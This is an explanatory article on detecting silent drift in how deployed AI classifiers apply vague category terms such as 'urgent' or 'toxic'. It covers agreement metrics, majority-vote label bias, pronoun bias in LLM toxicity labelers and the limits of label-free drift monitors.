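# Detecting silent drift in how deployed AI systems interpret category terms

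## What does it mean for a system's reading of a category term to drift?

Many deployed AI systems mainly sort cases into categories. A moderation filter picks out toxic comments, a help-desk system flags urgent tickets, and a data pipeline keeps "high-quality" documents. A category term is the word such a system sorts by, whether it appears in an instruction, a policy or a list of labels. People decide at the start how the system should apply the term, usually by labeling examples or writing instructions. The system then applies it for months or years to new cases, often for new people, and its decisions may stop matching those that the people it now serves would make. Silent drift is a growing mismatch of this kind that triggers no error message and no alarm in the metrics operators watch.

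### Vague terms and borderline cases

Such mismatches arise because most category terms are vague. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, it is widely agreed that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. A man of two meters is clearly tall and a man of 1.5 meters clearly is not, but further measuring will not settle whether a man of 1.8 meters is tall. "Urgent" is vague in the same way when applied to support tickets. A network outage across a whole office is clearly urgent and a request for a darker blue in the logo clearly is not, but a ticket from one employee who cannot print and has a meeting at three is a borderline case.

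The standard also depends on context. Dandelions are weeds to a person who looks after lawns and a crop to a farmer who sells them for food and wine. In *Vagueness*, an encyclopedia article on the cognitive science of the subject, Égré (2026) distinguishes two things that a vague word can leave open. One is a threshold. "Tall" means taller than some height, but the word does not fix that height. The other is which features count and how to weight them, as with "intelligent." People fill in both differently, so a 16-year-old and a 50-year-old will disagree about who is old. The same person can also waver, counting an elevator as a vehicle on one occasion but not on another.

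Égré illustrates the threshold with a curve. Suppose that people's thresholds for "tall" scatter around 180 cm in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The share of people who would call a man tall then rises smoothly with his height, from about 16% at 175 cm through 50% at 180 cm to 84% at 185 cm. If the center of the thresholds moves to 185 cm, as might happen in a taller country, the share who would call a man of 182 cm tall falls from about 66% to 27%, while the verdicts on men of 165 cm and 200 cm hardly change. A shifted threshold affects almost only borderline cases, but a change in the weights can also reverse verdicts that one group finds clear.

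### What a written definition leaves open

Writing down a category's definition helps, but it settles only some doubtful cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese. She divides his weight in kilograms by the square of his height in meters and checks whether the result exceeds 30. This calculation leaves some cases in doubt, and the weight-for-height chart she might try next does not account for his ratio of fat to muscle or the size of his bones. Unfamiliar cases are especially likely to stay open, because people do not develop criteria for decisions they have never had to make. A company that wrote its ticket policy before it sold a phone app will not have decided whether a crashed app is urgent.

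A policy team can define an "urgent" ticket as one about an outage that affects more than ten people. That rule is easy to apply, but it gives the word a new meaning, and people may not notice the change. Customers who see "urgent" on a screen will still read it in the ordinary sense.

Written rules are also open to interpretation when language models apply them. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic published for its AI model, Claude. They then had five openly available models judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. This measure counts a single dissenter as disagreement, and some of the rules are more abstract than a ticket queue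 would need (one requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit"). Still, all five models worked from identical text, so the text alone did not determine their judgments. A rule to minimize harm, for instance, can be read as covering only physical harm or as including emotional and reputational harm. When He and colleagues told the models which style of interpretation to follow, disagreement generally fell, though for some rules only a few of the styles they tried reduced it.

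### Readings and the interpretation gap

A written definition is therefore a poor guide to what a term covers in use. It is more useful to examine the term's reading, which is the set of cases to which a system or a group of people applies it in practice. The reference population is the group whose reading the system should match. For a help desk, this might be its current customers, and for a moderation filter, it might be the members of one forum. Whether the system has drifted is undefined until someone chooses this population.

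Write f(x) for the label that the system gives to a case x, and Y(x) for the label that the reference population gives it. The interpretation gap is the share of cases on which the two differ:

G = P(f(x) ≠ Y(x))

The probability is taken over the cases the system actually receives, so a gap of 0.06 means that the system and its population differ on six cases in a hundred.

Members of a population seldom all agree on a borderline case, so an analyst must choose whether Y(x) stands for the majority's label or the label of one member picked at random. With a random member's label, G stays above zero even for the best possible system, because members disagree. Some of that disagreement is error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical treatment of human labeling, separates which label each annotator believes is right from how reliably the annotator expresses that belief. A tired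 annotator who clicks the wrong button adds to the measured gap without holding a different reading. For these reasons, growth in G, measured the same way each time, is more informative than its level.

### Gold labels and Cohen's kappa

Developers rarely measure G against the people who now use a system. They measure it against gold labels, which are stored human labels treated as the correct answers and often chosen by majority vote. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a benchmark of harmful social media posts about US elections, had three annotators judge each post in each category and used the majority's answer.

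Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every set of gold labels results from choices that could have been made differently. Their plainest example is a standard mushroom dataset whose labels come from a field guide. Its compiler filed the species of unknown edibility under "poisonous", and no record survives of which species those were. A classifier that scores perfectly on this dataset has learned the category "poisonous or unknown" rather than "poisonous". *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) adds that using a single label per item favors the largest group of annotators. Gold labels thus record one group's reading at one date, and a system can keep matching them after the group it serves has changed.

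Raw agreement with gold labels, or between any two labelers, can also flatter. Suppose that two people each mark 10% of tickets as urgent at random, without opening them. They will agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of tickets, mostly because both leave most tickets unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each labeler uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If the two people do open the tickets and agree on 91% of them, kappa is only (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

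Human labelers often agree only weakly on the terms that matter here. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.27 for the emotion dataset GoEmotions and 0.46 for the hate speech dataset HateXplain. These figures are best treated as rough, because both are second-hand and Cohen's kappa compares only two labelers at a time. They still suggest that a sizable share of cases involving such terms is borderline even among the people who labeled them.

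### The three things that can move

The formula for the gap contains three ingredients, which a longer form brings out:

G = Σ P(x) · P(f(x) ≠ Y(x) | x)

The sum runs over all cases x. G can change because of a change in f, in Y, or in P(x), the mix of cases the system receives.

A change in f is a change in the system, such as when the operator installs a new model version, edits the prompt or adjusts a cutoff score. The policy's wording may stay the same. He et al. found that all five of their models leaned toward broad interpretations overall, but by different amounts and not for every rule. Most of the models interpreted a rule about avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. An operator who swaps one model for another may therefore unintentionally change how the system reads an unchanged rule.

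A change in Y is a change in meaning. It can happen because new people apply the term differently or because the same people change their minds. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of the second. A reader of real-estate news who is looking for an apartment finds articles on dwelling houses relevant and articles on holiday homes irrelevant. Once she has bought a home and starts to plan a vacation, the holiday-home articles become relevant and the dwelling-house articles irrelevant, though the articles themselves haven't changed. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives a medical example, in which new knowledge changes the probable diagnosis for a given set of symptoms.

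A change in P(x) is a change in the case mix, and it can widen the gap even when neither the system nor anyone's opinion has changed. Suppose a system and its users differ on 2% of clear tickets and 40% of borderline ones. If one ticket in ten is borderline, the gap is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.058. If a product launch raises the borderline share to three in ten, the gap becomes 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.134, although the rate of disagreement on each kind of ticket is the same as before.

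Machine-learning researchers have established names for two of these movements. Concept drift corresponds to a change in meaning. The right label for the same case changes, which is written as a change in P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the case. Covariate shift is a change in the case mix, P(X), while P(Y|X) stays the same. *CaDrift* (2026), which presents a generator of artificial drifting data, gives the example of images in which the weather changes but what counts as a car does not. Neither term covers a new model version or prompt, because both describe the cases and their right labels, which exist independently of the system.

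Papers use different terms for drift, which can mislead readers. Many call concept drift "real drift" and covariate shift "virtual drift". Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of cases and labels, which includes both. Gama and colleagues use "population drift" for a change in the population that supplies the cases, not in the people who judge them. The distinction between real and virtual drift matters in practice. According to *What Changed?* (2026), a paper on drift detectors that identify the kind of change, real drift calls for retraining, whereas retraining after purely virtual drift wastes labels and can make a model's confidence scores less accurate.

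Whether the arrival of a new population counts as concept drift or covariate shift depends on what x includes. If x is only the text of a ticket, the arrival of customers who judge the same text differently is concept drift. If x also records which customer sent the ticket, those tickets are new cases, and the same event is formally covariate shift. The narrower definition of x suits the problem better because it doesn't hide the fact that two groups would label the same words differently. In practice, new customers usually bring new kinds of tickets as well as new standards, so P(X) and P(Y|X) change at the same time.

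A new model version changes the reading as soon as it is deployed, while a new user population tends to arrive gradually, so old and new standards coexist among users for some months. Old standards can also return, as they do in fashion, and an operator who has discarded last year's reading may need it again.

### How an unchanged system drifts

A system whose weights, prompt and settings never change can still drift relative to its users, because G compares the two and can change when either does. Engineers who verify that the software is identical to last year's have confirmed that f is constant, but they still don't know whether Y has changed.

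An error of this kind is silent because each output looks normal on its own. The system returns a label from the permitted list, with its usual speed and confidence. The label also matches someone's reading of the term, perhaps that of the original annotators, the policy team or last year's customers, though not the intended one. An engineer who reviews a disputed case will therefore often find the label defensible and close the complaint. Monitoring the incoming cases may not reveal the error either, since pure concept drift leaves their distribution unchanged.

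### An invented example: "urgent" tickets

Suppose a company sells business software and runs a support system that marks incoming tickets as "urgent". Its established customers are technology firms, whose staff labeled the tickets used to set up the system. The company then starts selling to payroll offices without changing the system. Each group sends 1,000 tickets, and the users in each group say which of their own tickets they would have marked as urgent.

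| Number of tickets | Established users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| All tickets | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| System marks "urgent" | 200 | 200 |
| Users would mark "urgent" | 200 | 200 |
| Both the system and the users | 170 | 50 |
| The system only | 30 | 150 |
| The users only | 30 | 150 |
| Neither | 770 | 650 |

The flag rate, the share of cases to which the system applies the term, is 20% for both groups, which is the rate both want. For the established users, the system mostly flags the tickets they would have flagged. For the payroll offices, it flags 150 tickets they would have left in the ordinary queue and misses 150 they needed answered at once.

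A stricter or looser threshold cannot explain the second column. If the system and the payroll offices ranked tickets on the same scale and each took the top 200, they would take the same 200. The payroll offices must be ranking by something else. The technology firms count a ticket as urgent when a service is down, and the system learned that from them. A payroll clerk cares more about the date, so a small fault in a tax table two days before payday is urgent, while a crashed test server can wait until Monday.

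## Why do overall metrics stay steady while the readings diverge?

An operator who tracked only the flag rate in this example would see 20% both before and after the payroll offices arrived. But the system's labels match the established users' on 170 + 770 = 940 of their 1,000 tickets, or 94%, and the payroll offices' on only 50 + 650 = 700 of their 1,000, or 70%. Because the system and the users each flag 20% of tickets in both groups, chance would produce 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.68) / 0.32 ≈ 0.81 for the established users and (0.70 − 0.68) / 0.32 ≈ 0.06 for the payroll offices. Flagging one ticket in five at random would match the payroll offices' labels almost as often as the system does.

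The company can compute these figures only if it has labels from the payroll offices. Without them it must rely on totals, averages and old test scores, all of which can stay steady while the gap grows.

### Errors that cancel

The flag rate holds still because the two kinds of error push it in opposite directions. Write a for the share of cases that only the system flags and b for the share that only the users would flag. Then:

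system's flag rate − users' flag rate = a − b

interpretation gap G = a + b

For the payroll offices, a and b are both 0.15, so the difference is zero and the gap is 0.30. For the established users, both are 0.03, so the difference is also zero but the gap is only 0.06. Any figure that depends only on totals, such as the number of urgent tickets per week, has the same weakness. An operator can create the cancellation by accident, because setting the cutoff so that the system flags as many tickets as the users would makes a equal to b, whatever the size of the gap.

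If the system and its users both flag 20% of cases, they can disagree on anywhere from 0 to 40% of cases, with the maximum reached when they never flag the same one. That maximum is smaller for rarer terms, so raw agreement looks good even in the worst case. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) uses a set of news comments, 7.6% of which human raters call toxic. Two labelers who each flagged 7.6% of those comments, with none in common, would still agree on 84.8% of the set.

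Kappa corrects for this, but it also depends on how common the term is. Agreement of 94% gives a kappa of 0.81 when both sides flag 20% of cases, but only 0.37 when both flag 5%. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) traces this paradox of high agreement with low kappa to Feinstein and Cicchetti. A fall in kappa may therefore mean only that urgent tickets have become rarer. Comparisons of kappa across months or groups should show the flag rates next to it.

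### A small group in a large pool

Suppose now that the company does collect labels from all its users, but reports one agreement figure for everyone. If the new users send a share w of the tickets, pooled agreement is:

A = (1 − w) × 0.94 + w × 0.70

| New users' share of tickets | Pooled agreement | Pooled kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.0% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 91.6% | 0.74 |
| 30% | 86.8% | 0.59 |
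| 50% | 82.0% | 0.44 |

When the payroll offices send a tenth of all tickets, the system is wrong on 30% of their tickets, but pooled agreement has dropped by only 2.4 points. An alarm set at 90% would not go off until they sent a sixth of all tickets. If their share grew by one percentage point a month, pooled agreement would fall by about a quarter of a point a month, and a monitor that compared each month with the previous one would probably never trigger an alert.

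Sampling error makes such a small drop hard to detect. A team that checks 200 random tickets a month can expect its figure to vary about 3.3 points either side of a true value of 94% by chance. The same number of checks on payroll tickets alone would give 70%, plus or minus about 6 points, which is clearly below 94%.

An improvement elsewhere can hide the drop completely. If an update raised agreement with the established users from 94% to 96.7%, while agreement with the new users, a tenth of the total, was 70%, the pooled figure would be 0.9 × 0.967 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 94%, the same as before. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes a similar effect among categories, where the most common classes can dominate a pooled score and mask weak performance on the rare ones.

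### A frozen test set

Many teams also score each version of the system on a test set of old cases with gold labels. For the help desk, these would be tickets that technology firms wrote and labeled. The score does not reflect today's tickets or what today's users think about them, so an unchanged system will get the same score however many payroll offices have signed up.

Small fluctuations occur when the system is a language model, because it may answer the same question differently on another day. Yue and Vance had Claude relabel about 60,000 comments, and 2.4% of its flags changed. That variation comes from the model and carries no information about the users.

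The test set can also block a repair. Suppose the payroll offices now send half of all tickets, so live agreement has fallen to 82%. An engineer builds a replacement that agrees with each group on 90% of its tickets. Live agreement would rise by eight points, but the score on the frozen test set would fall from 94% to 90%, and a release check that forbids any drop would reject the better system. The test set still works well for detecting changes in the system itself.

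### Majority votes and the minority reading

Even a fresh test set can leave out a group's reading if its gold labels come from majority votes. Suppose payroll clerks make up 30% of the people who label tickets, and each ticket goes to five labelers picked at random. On some tickets, every clerk would choose one label and everyone else would choose another. The clerks' label wins only when at least three of the five labelers are clerks, which happens for 16% of those tickets. If clerks are 10% of the labelers, it happens for fewer than 1%. Using more labelers per ticket makes this worse, because the bigger group wins more reliably on a larger panel.

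In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) looked for this effect in three datasets that had kept every individual vote. They computed kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority label on the items that annotator had seen. For the label "disgust", 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. In a dataset on positive and negative sentiment, more than 450 of 1,481 did. For "joy", by contrast, the majority label matched most annotators about equally well.

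Some of these annotators may have been careless or misunderstood the task. But average agreement also differed between racial groups in the sentiment data, which carelessness alone would not easily explain. A system trained and tested on such majority labels could score 100% and still contradict the consistent judgment of a third of its annotators.

### Disagreement deconvolution

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) worked out how much majority voting inflates scores. Standard metrics measure how many gold labels a classifier matches, but they wanted to know how many people would agree with the classifier. Counting raw votes would understate agreement because some votes are slips, so they defined a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if asked about the same item many times. Their method has four steps.

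1. Estimate how often people slip. Some datasets show the same item to the same person twice. If p is the chance that a vote differs from the voter's primary label, then two votes contradict each other when exactly one of them is a slip, so the rate of self-contradiction is r = 2p(1 − p). Solving for p gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2. Because people waver more on borderline items, Gordon and colleagues computed this separately for items with similar vote shares. Where 55% to 60% of votes were for "toxic", r was 0.291, so p was about 0.176.

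2. Remove the slips from the votes. With two possible labels and an observed vote share v, the corrected share is (v − p) / (1 − 2p), with negative results set to zero. If six of ten people call a comment toxic, the corrected share is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352) ≈ 0.65. The correction moves every item toward its majority, but leaves a real minority in place.

3. Build a new test set by drawing labels at random from the corrected shares, about ten per item.

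4. Compute any ordinary metric against the new labels. A classifier that calls this comment toxic is now right about 65% of the time, where the old test set would have given it full credit.

They applied this to 1.8 million online comments that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had collected to train toxicity filters. One classifier was hypothetical and always gave the majority's answer, which no real system can improve on. Another was a neural network with a popular design from a public competition on the same data. The table gives three metrics for each. ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, and guessing at random gives 0.5. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic comments that are flagged.

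| Metric | Ideal classifier, majority labels | Ideal classifier, corrected | Real classifier, majority labels | Real classifier, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 1.0 | 0.734 | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.774 | 0.527 | 0.514 |
| Recall | 1.0 | 0.494 | 0.827 | 0.499 |

The real classifier's ROC AUC was already close to the ceiling, so better engineering could hardly have raised it. Most of the shortfall from a perfect score came from people disagreeing with each other.

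Recall fell much further than precision, and a hypothetical set of 1,000 comments shows why. Most people call 80 of the comments toxic (75% on average), and only a minority call the other 920 toxic (7% on average). The ideal classifier flags only the 80. Measured against individual judgments, its precision is 75%. With one judgment per comment, we would expect about 60 "toxic" judgments on the 80 flagged comments and 64 on the other 920, so recall is only 48%.

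The size of the correction varied by term. For the same kind of ideal classifier, corrected accuracy was 62.6% for the credibility of news articles, 79.5% for adult content, 91.1% for everyday objects in photographs, and 99.7% for identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses.

These numbers are estimates. For datasets without repeated votes, Gordon and colleagues predicted each person's label from those of similar people. With this alternative, the ideal classifier's estimated ROC AUC on the toxicity data was 0.806 instead of 0.734. They also checked the method on 577 comments that some annotators had labeled three or more times. It brought the measured accuracy 27% closer to the value based on those annotators' most frequent labels, but much of the error remained.

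Later work turned from correcting scores to deciding whose labels should count. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Lam and colleagues proposed that developers explicitly choose which people a model should follow, as if composing a jury. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) was a competition on learning from annotators' disagreements. Researchers were increasingly keeping individual labels, which *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) described as a paradigm shift in data collection.

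Keeping every vote protects a minority among the annotators, but not users who arrived after the data was labeled. Gordon and colleagues listed two related problems among their method's limits: the annotators may not resemble the people the deployed system affects, and an annotator's own primary label may change over time.

### Replacing one instrument for "toxic" with another

Many websites and researchers now have to swap one automatic reading of "toxic" for another. For years they used Perspective API, a Jigsaw service that scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw will end the service after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It accepted requests for new or increased usage only until February 2026 and won't offer direct help with migration.

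Large language models are the obvious replacement. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, a reply advises users of the Perspective plugin to use Discourse's AI and automation features instead. One forum owner objects that an earlier model he tried was not good enough for his community.

An operator who makes this switch will probably compare the new labeler with human labels on a few hundred comments, look at the overall agreement and adjust the cutoff until the flag rate seems right. Yue and Vance studied what can still go wrong after such a check. They took 1.25 million comments from news sites, each with votes from several crowd raters, and treated a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters did. They asked Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, the same question as the raters, and also gave a sample of the comments to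 Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and five openly available models. Because Perspective no longer admits new users, they used Detoxify, an older classifier trained on data from Jigsaw, in its place.

All the language models wrongly flagged comments that address somebody as "you" more often than other comments. The next table covers only comments that the crowd considered harmless.

| Labeler | Share flagged, no "you" | Share flagged, four or more |
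|---|---|---|
| A single human rater | 6% | 10% |
| Detoxify | 3% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku | 12% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet | 17% | 52% |

The count includes related words such as "your". Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

This error matters because people replying to a comment tend to address its writer, so "you" is more common deeper in a thread. Among the harmless comments, 23% of those that open a thread contain a word like "you", compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. Haiku therefore made more false alarms deeper in the threads. In its labels, toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, whereas in the human labels it falls by 0.12 points. A researcher who relied on Haiku would conclude that online discussions escalate, which the human labels don't support.

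To test whether the word "you" itself caused the false rise, Yue and Vance took a sample of about 60,000 comments and changed every "you" to "they", along with the related forms, in the 24,116 that had one. Two thirds of the false rise disappeared, and all of it did when they compared only comments within the same thread. When they instead changed "they" to "you" in harmless replies, Haiku's flag rate rose from 9.8% to 14.6%. No human judged the rewritten comments, so Yue and Vance had to assume that changing the pronouns didn't change how toxic the comments really were.

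The evidence suggests that the models were not detecting rudeness that the crowd had overlooked. Among harmless comments that received no votes for toxicity, insult or similar labels, Haiku flagged 8% of those without the word "you" and 43% of those that used it four or more times. Other raters, who had seen the comment each reply answered, also found no rise with depth.

None of the obvious repairs eliminated the false rise. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself made it larger, as did showing Haiku the preceding comment. Giving Haiku eight labeled examples also made it larger, even though agreement with the crowd improved from a kappa of 0.25 to 0.27. About a third of the false rise remained at a cutoff where Haiku flagged as many comments as the crowd did. An operator watching the flag rate would have seen a perfect match at that cutoff, but Haiku still flagged harmless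 comments with four or more words addressing someone five times as often as those with none.

### Why a high kappa does not locate the errors

Agreement scores measure how many errors a labeler makes, but not where they occur. Yue and Vance give an example in which 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6, and each depth has the same number of comments. A labeler catches 80% of the toxic comments at every depth. It also flags 5% of the harmless comments at depth 0, 6% at depth 1, and so on up to 11% at depth 6. Its flag rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 12.5% at depth 0 and 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 17.9% at depth 6. Overall, the labeler agrees with the humans on 91% of comments and has a kappa of 0.58, but its labels show toxicity rising steadily with depth when the true rate is constant.

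A general proof shows that the difference between the trend in a labeler's flags and the trend in human labels is exactly the sum of three parts. The first comes from errors that are spread evenly. The second comes from false alarms that are more frequent in some places than in others, and the third comes from correct flags that vary in the same way. If the labeler flags toxic comments more often than harmless ones, evenly spread errors can only flatten a real trend, and only uneven errors can create a trend or reverse one.

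A second proof shows that a labeler's kappa does not determine the trend it reports. If a labeler flags 7.6% of the news comments, as the crowd does, and reaches a kappa of 0.9, it differs from the crowd on about 1.4% of them, or some 17,600 comments, half of them false alarms and half misses. Kappa stays the same wherever those errors occur. If the false alarms are in the deepest replies and the misses are near the top, the labeler reports that toxicity rises by 1.65 points per level, and if the positions are swapped, it reports a fall of 1.30 points. Other arrangements can produce any value in between, to within a tiny step, while the human figure is a fall of 0.12. At a kappa of 0.5, the range widens to between a fall of 3.02 points and a rise of 7.12.

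Checking comments in isolation cannot answer some questions, such as whether toxic comments draw toxic replies. Yue and Vance show that human labels on single comments, however many, cannot give an unbiased answer unless both the comment and its reply are labeled in some pairs.

These proofs show what can happen, but real labelers usually do better than the worst case. In six of the seven collections of conversations tested, labelers with a higher kappa tended to distort the trend less, and none with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed a trend. On the news comments, the language models all scored between 0.10 and 0.33, below the 0.43 of a single human rater, so an ordinary check would have raised doubts about them. But it would not have helped to choose among them, because when all seven flagged as many comments as the crowd, the two Claude models agreed with the crowd best or nearly best and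 distorted the trend most.

A standard statistical correction estimates the labeler's overall error rate and rescales the result accordingly. Applied to Haiku, it increased the false rise from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level, because the formula assumes that errors are spread evenly.

These findings come only from English data, and the only commercial models tested were Anthropic's. On forums other than the news sites, Haiku over-flagged comments containing "you" less when asked each forum's own question, and in conversations between people and chatbots, a single "you" made no difference. Even so, this kind of bias can distort comparisons between communities. Of the 74 pairs of news sites that the human labels clearly rank by share of toxic comments, Haiku's labels reversed the order of 16.

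### What to report instead

An operator can avoid most of these traps by breaking the results down before averaging them. The first breakdown is by population, with separate rates for the two directions of error. For the help desk, with a tenth of the tickets from payroll offices, the report would look like this:

| Measure | Established users | Payroll offices | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 94% | 70% | 91.6% |
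| Non-urgent tickets marked urgent | 3.75% | 18.75% | 5.25% |
| Urgent tickets missed | 15% | 75% | 21% |

The system misses three quarters of the payroll offices' urgent tickets, but neither the flag rate nor the pooled agreement shows this. Missed tickets and false alarms are worth reporting separately because a missed ticket leaves a clerk waiting, while a false alarm takes up the support staff's time.

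The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) lists two measures for this purpose, the false positive equality difference and the false negative equality difference. Each adds up how far every group's error rate is from the overall rate. For the help desk, they come to 1.5 + 13.5 = 15 points for false alarms and 6 + 54 = 60 points for misses. A single number is convenient for triggering an alert, but the table is more useful to the person who has to respond to it.

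Scoring each group separately requires labels from each group, but a first check needs only a few. With 100 labeled payroll tickets and 70% agreement, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. That sample is too small to track slow changes, but more than enough to rule out 94% agreement.

A breakdown by type of case shows what the two readings disagree about. The payroll offices' 1,000 tickets might divide as follows:

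| Type of ticket | Tickets | Only the system says urgent | Only the users say urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service down, payday near | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Service down, payday far off | 150 | 135 | 3 |
| Small fault, payday near | 170 | 4 | 135 |
| Everything else | 620 | 6 | 7 |

Nine tenths of the errors fall into the two middle rows, and the errors in one row run in the opposite direction from those in the other. An engineer could tell from this table, without asking a payroll clerk, that the missing criterion is the date.

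The type of case also affects how users experience an error. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, had 225 people judge fictional classifiers that sorted sentences about buying a laptop or a jacket. Three of the classifiers were each right 73% of the time, but one made its mistakes on easy sentences, one on difficult sentences and one on sentences that nobody could classify with confidence. People rated their accuracy differently, and mistakes on harder sentences hurt people's opinion of a classifier less. Reporting clear and borderline cases separately therefore comes closer to what users notice. It also draws attention to errors on borderline cases, which users are less likely to complain about.

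The types have to be fine enough to isolate the cause. Among comments that humans considered harmless, Yue and Vance found that Haiku's flag rate rose by 1.02 points per level of reply. Sorting those comments by whether they contained "you" reduced the rise to 0.20 points, and only sorting them by the number of such words eliminated it.

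## Can the drift be detected without new human labels?

The breakdowns that exposed the payroll offices' problem all require labels from payroll clerks, and those labels are expensive. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, estimated that paying crowd workers to check 0.5% of each day's tweets for hate speech would have cost $50,000 a day. Operators would prefer to detect drift from data they already have, such as the incoming cases, the system's labels and its confidence in them.

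Waiting for later outcomes can rarely replace new human labels. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but no later event shows whether a ticket was urgent in the sense a payroll clerk means. The company may never find out unless someone asks the clerks or they complain.

### A proof of the limit

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the cases that arrive in a month, and let f be a system that has not changed. A label-free statistic T may combine the cases with the system's labels and confidence scores in any way. But f computes those labels and scores from the cases alone, so for some fixed function g:

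T = g(x₁, …, xₙ)

The distribution of T therefore depends only on P(X), the distribution of the cases, so it doesn't change when only P(Y|X) does. This also holds when a language model's answers vary randomly.

This applies to the flag rate, the average confidence, the share of cases near the cutoff and any combination of them. A more sophisticated monitor doesn't help, because its output is also computed from the same cases.

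Suppose the help desk's established customers, the technology firms, send the same kinds of tickets as before but now care about deadlines rather than outages, and the interpretation gap grows from 6% to 30%. The system still marks 20% of tickets as urgent, with the same confidence, and every chart stays flat. The unlabeled tickets alone cannot show how large the gap is, because they are compatible with any gap from 0 to 100%.

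The proof doesn't apply if either of its two premises fails. The first is that P(X) stays the same, which is unlikely when new customers arrive. The second is that T contains nothing that depends on Y. This fails if T includes complaints or corrections, which depend on Y because users produce them. An operator can also assume that meanings change only when the cases do, but if that assumption is wrong, a finding of no drift may be wrong too.

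### Eleven years of loans

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, ran such monitors on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, made between 2008 and 2018. He trained a simple model to predict defaults from the 2008 loans and then applied it, unchanged, to each later year. Two of his four monitors used the population stability index (PSI), which compares how cases are spread over a set of bins now and at the start:

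PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q / p)

Here p is a bin's share of cases at the start and q is its share now. The index is 0 when no bin's share has changed, and by a common rule of thumb, values above 0.2 count as drift. One PSI tracked the borrowers' characteristics, such as income, and the other tracked the model's scores. The remaining two monitors tracked how uncertain the predictions were and how the model's confidence was distributed.

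To imitate pure concept drift, Solozobov reversed the recorded outcomes of 3% of loans in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013 onward, and changed nothing else. All four monitors gave values identical to the originals in all ten years. This was inevitable because the monitors don't use the outcomes, and Solozobov presents it as a check on the software rather than a discovery. He also added noise to three of the borrowers' characteristics. The noise changed the monitors' values, but reversing outcomes as well made no further difference.

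Borrowers and lending standards changed a good deal over the decade, and even without any tampering, the combined alarm reached "critical" in 2011 and stayed there through 2018. In 2013, an operator would have seen the same critical alarm with no outcomes altered as with a quarter of them altered. This is a harsh test because Solozobov compared every year with 2008. An operator who regularly updated the model and its baseline would probably see fewer alarms.

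### A large shift that a conformal test misses

A conformal test scores how typical each new case and its true label are compared with earlier ones, then converts the score into a p-value, roughly the share of cases that are no more typical. As long as the data come from one unchanging source, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test accumulates evidence against an even spread and raises an alarm when that evidence grows large.

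*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a change that such a test cannot detect. Each case consists of a number x and a true value y. At first, x and y each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5, so the best prediction of y is x/2. The test scores each case by how probable its y is, given its x, under this original relationship.

The averages then jump to 20 for x and 10 for y. The best prediction becomes 10 + (x − 20)/2, which is still x/2. The scores keep their old distribution and the p-values stay evenly spread, although the old and new cases form two separate clusters on a plot. A much smaller jump, to averages of 2 and 2, changes the best prediction to 2 + (x − 2)/2 = x/2 + 1. In a simulation with 10,000 cases before and after the change, the test found overwhelming evidence of this smaller jump.

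In this construction, P(X) changes enormously while P(Y|X) stays the same. That is the reverse of concept drift with stable inputs, although Solozobov cites the construction as a formal account of it. The test fails even with the true labels, and the forecaster's predictions remain as accurate as before.

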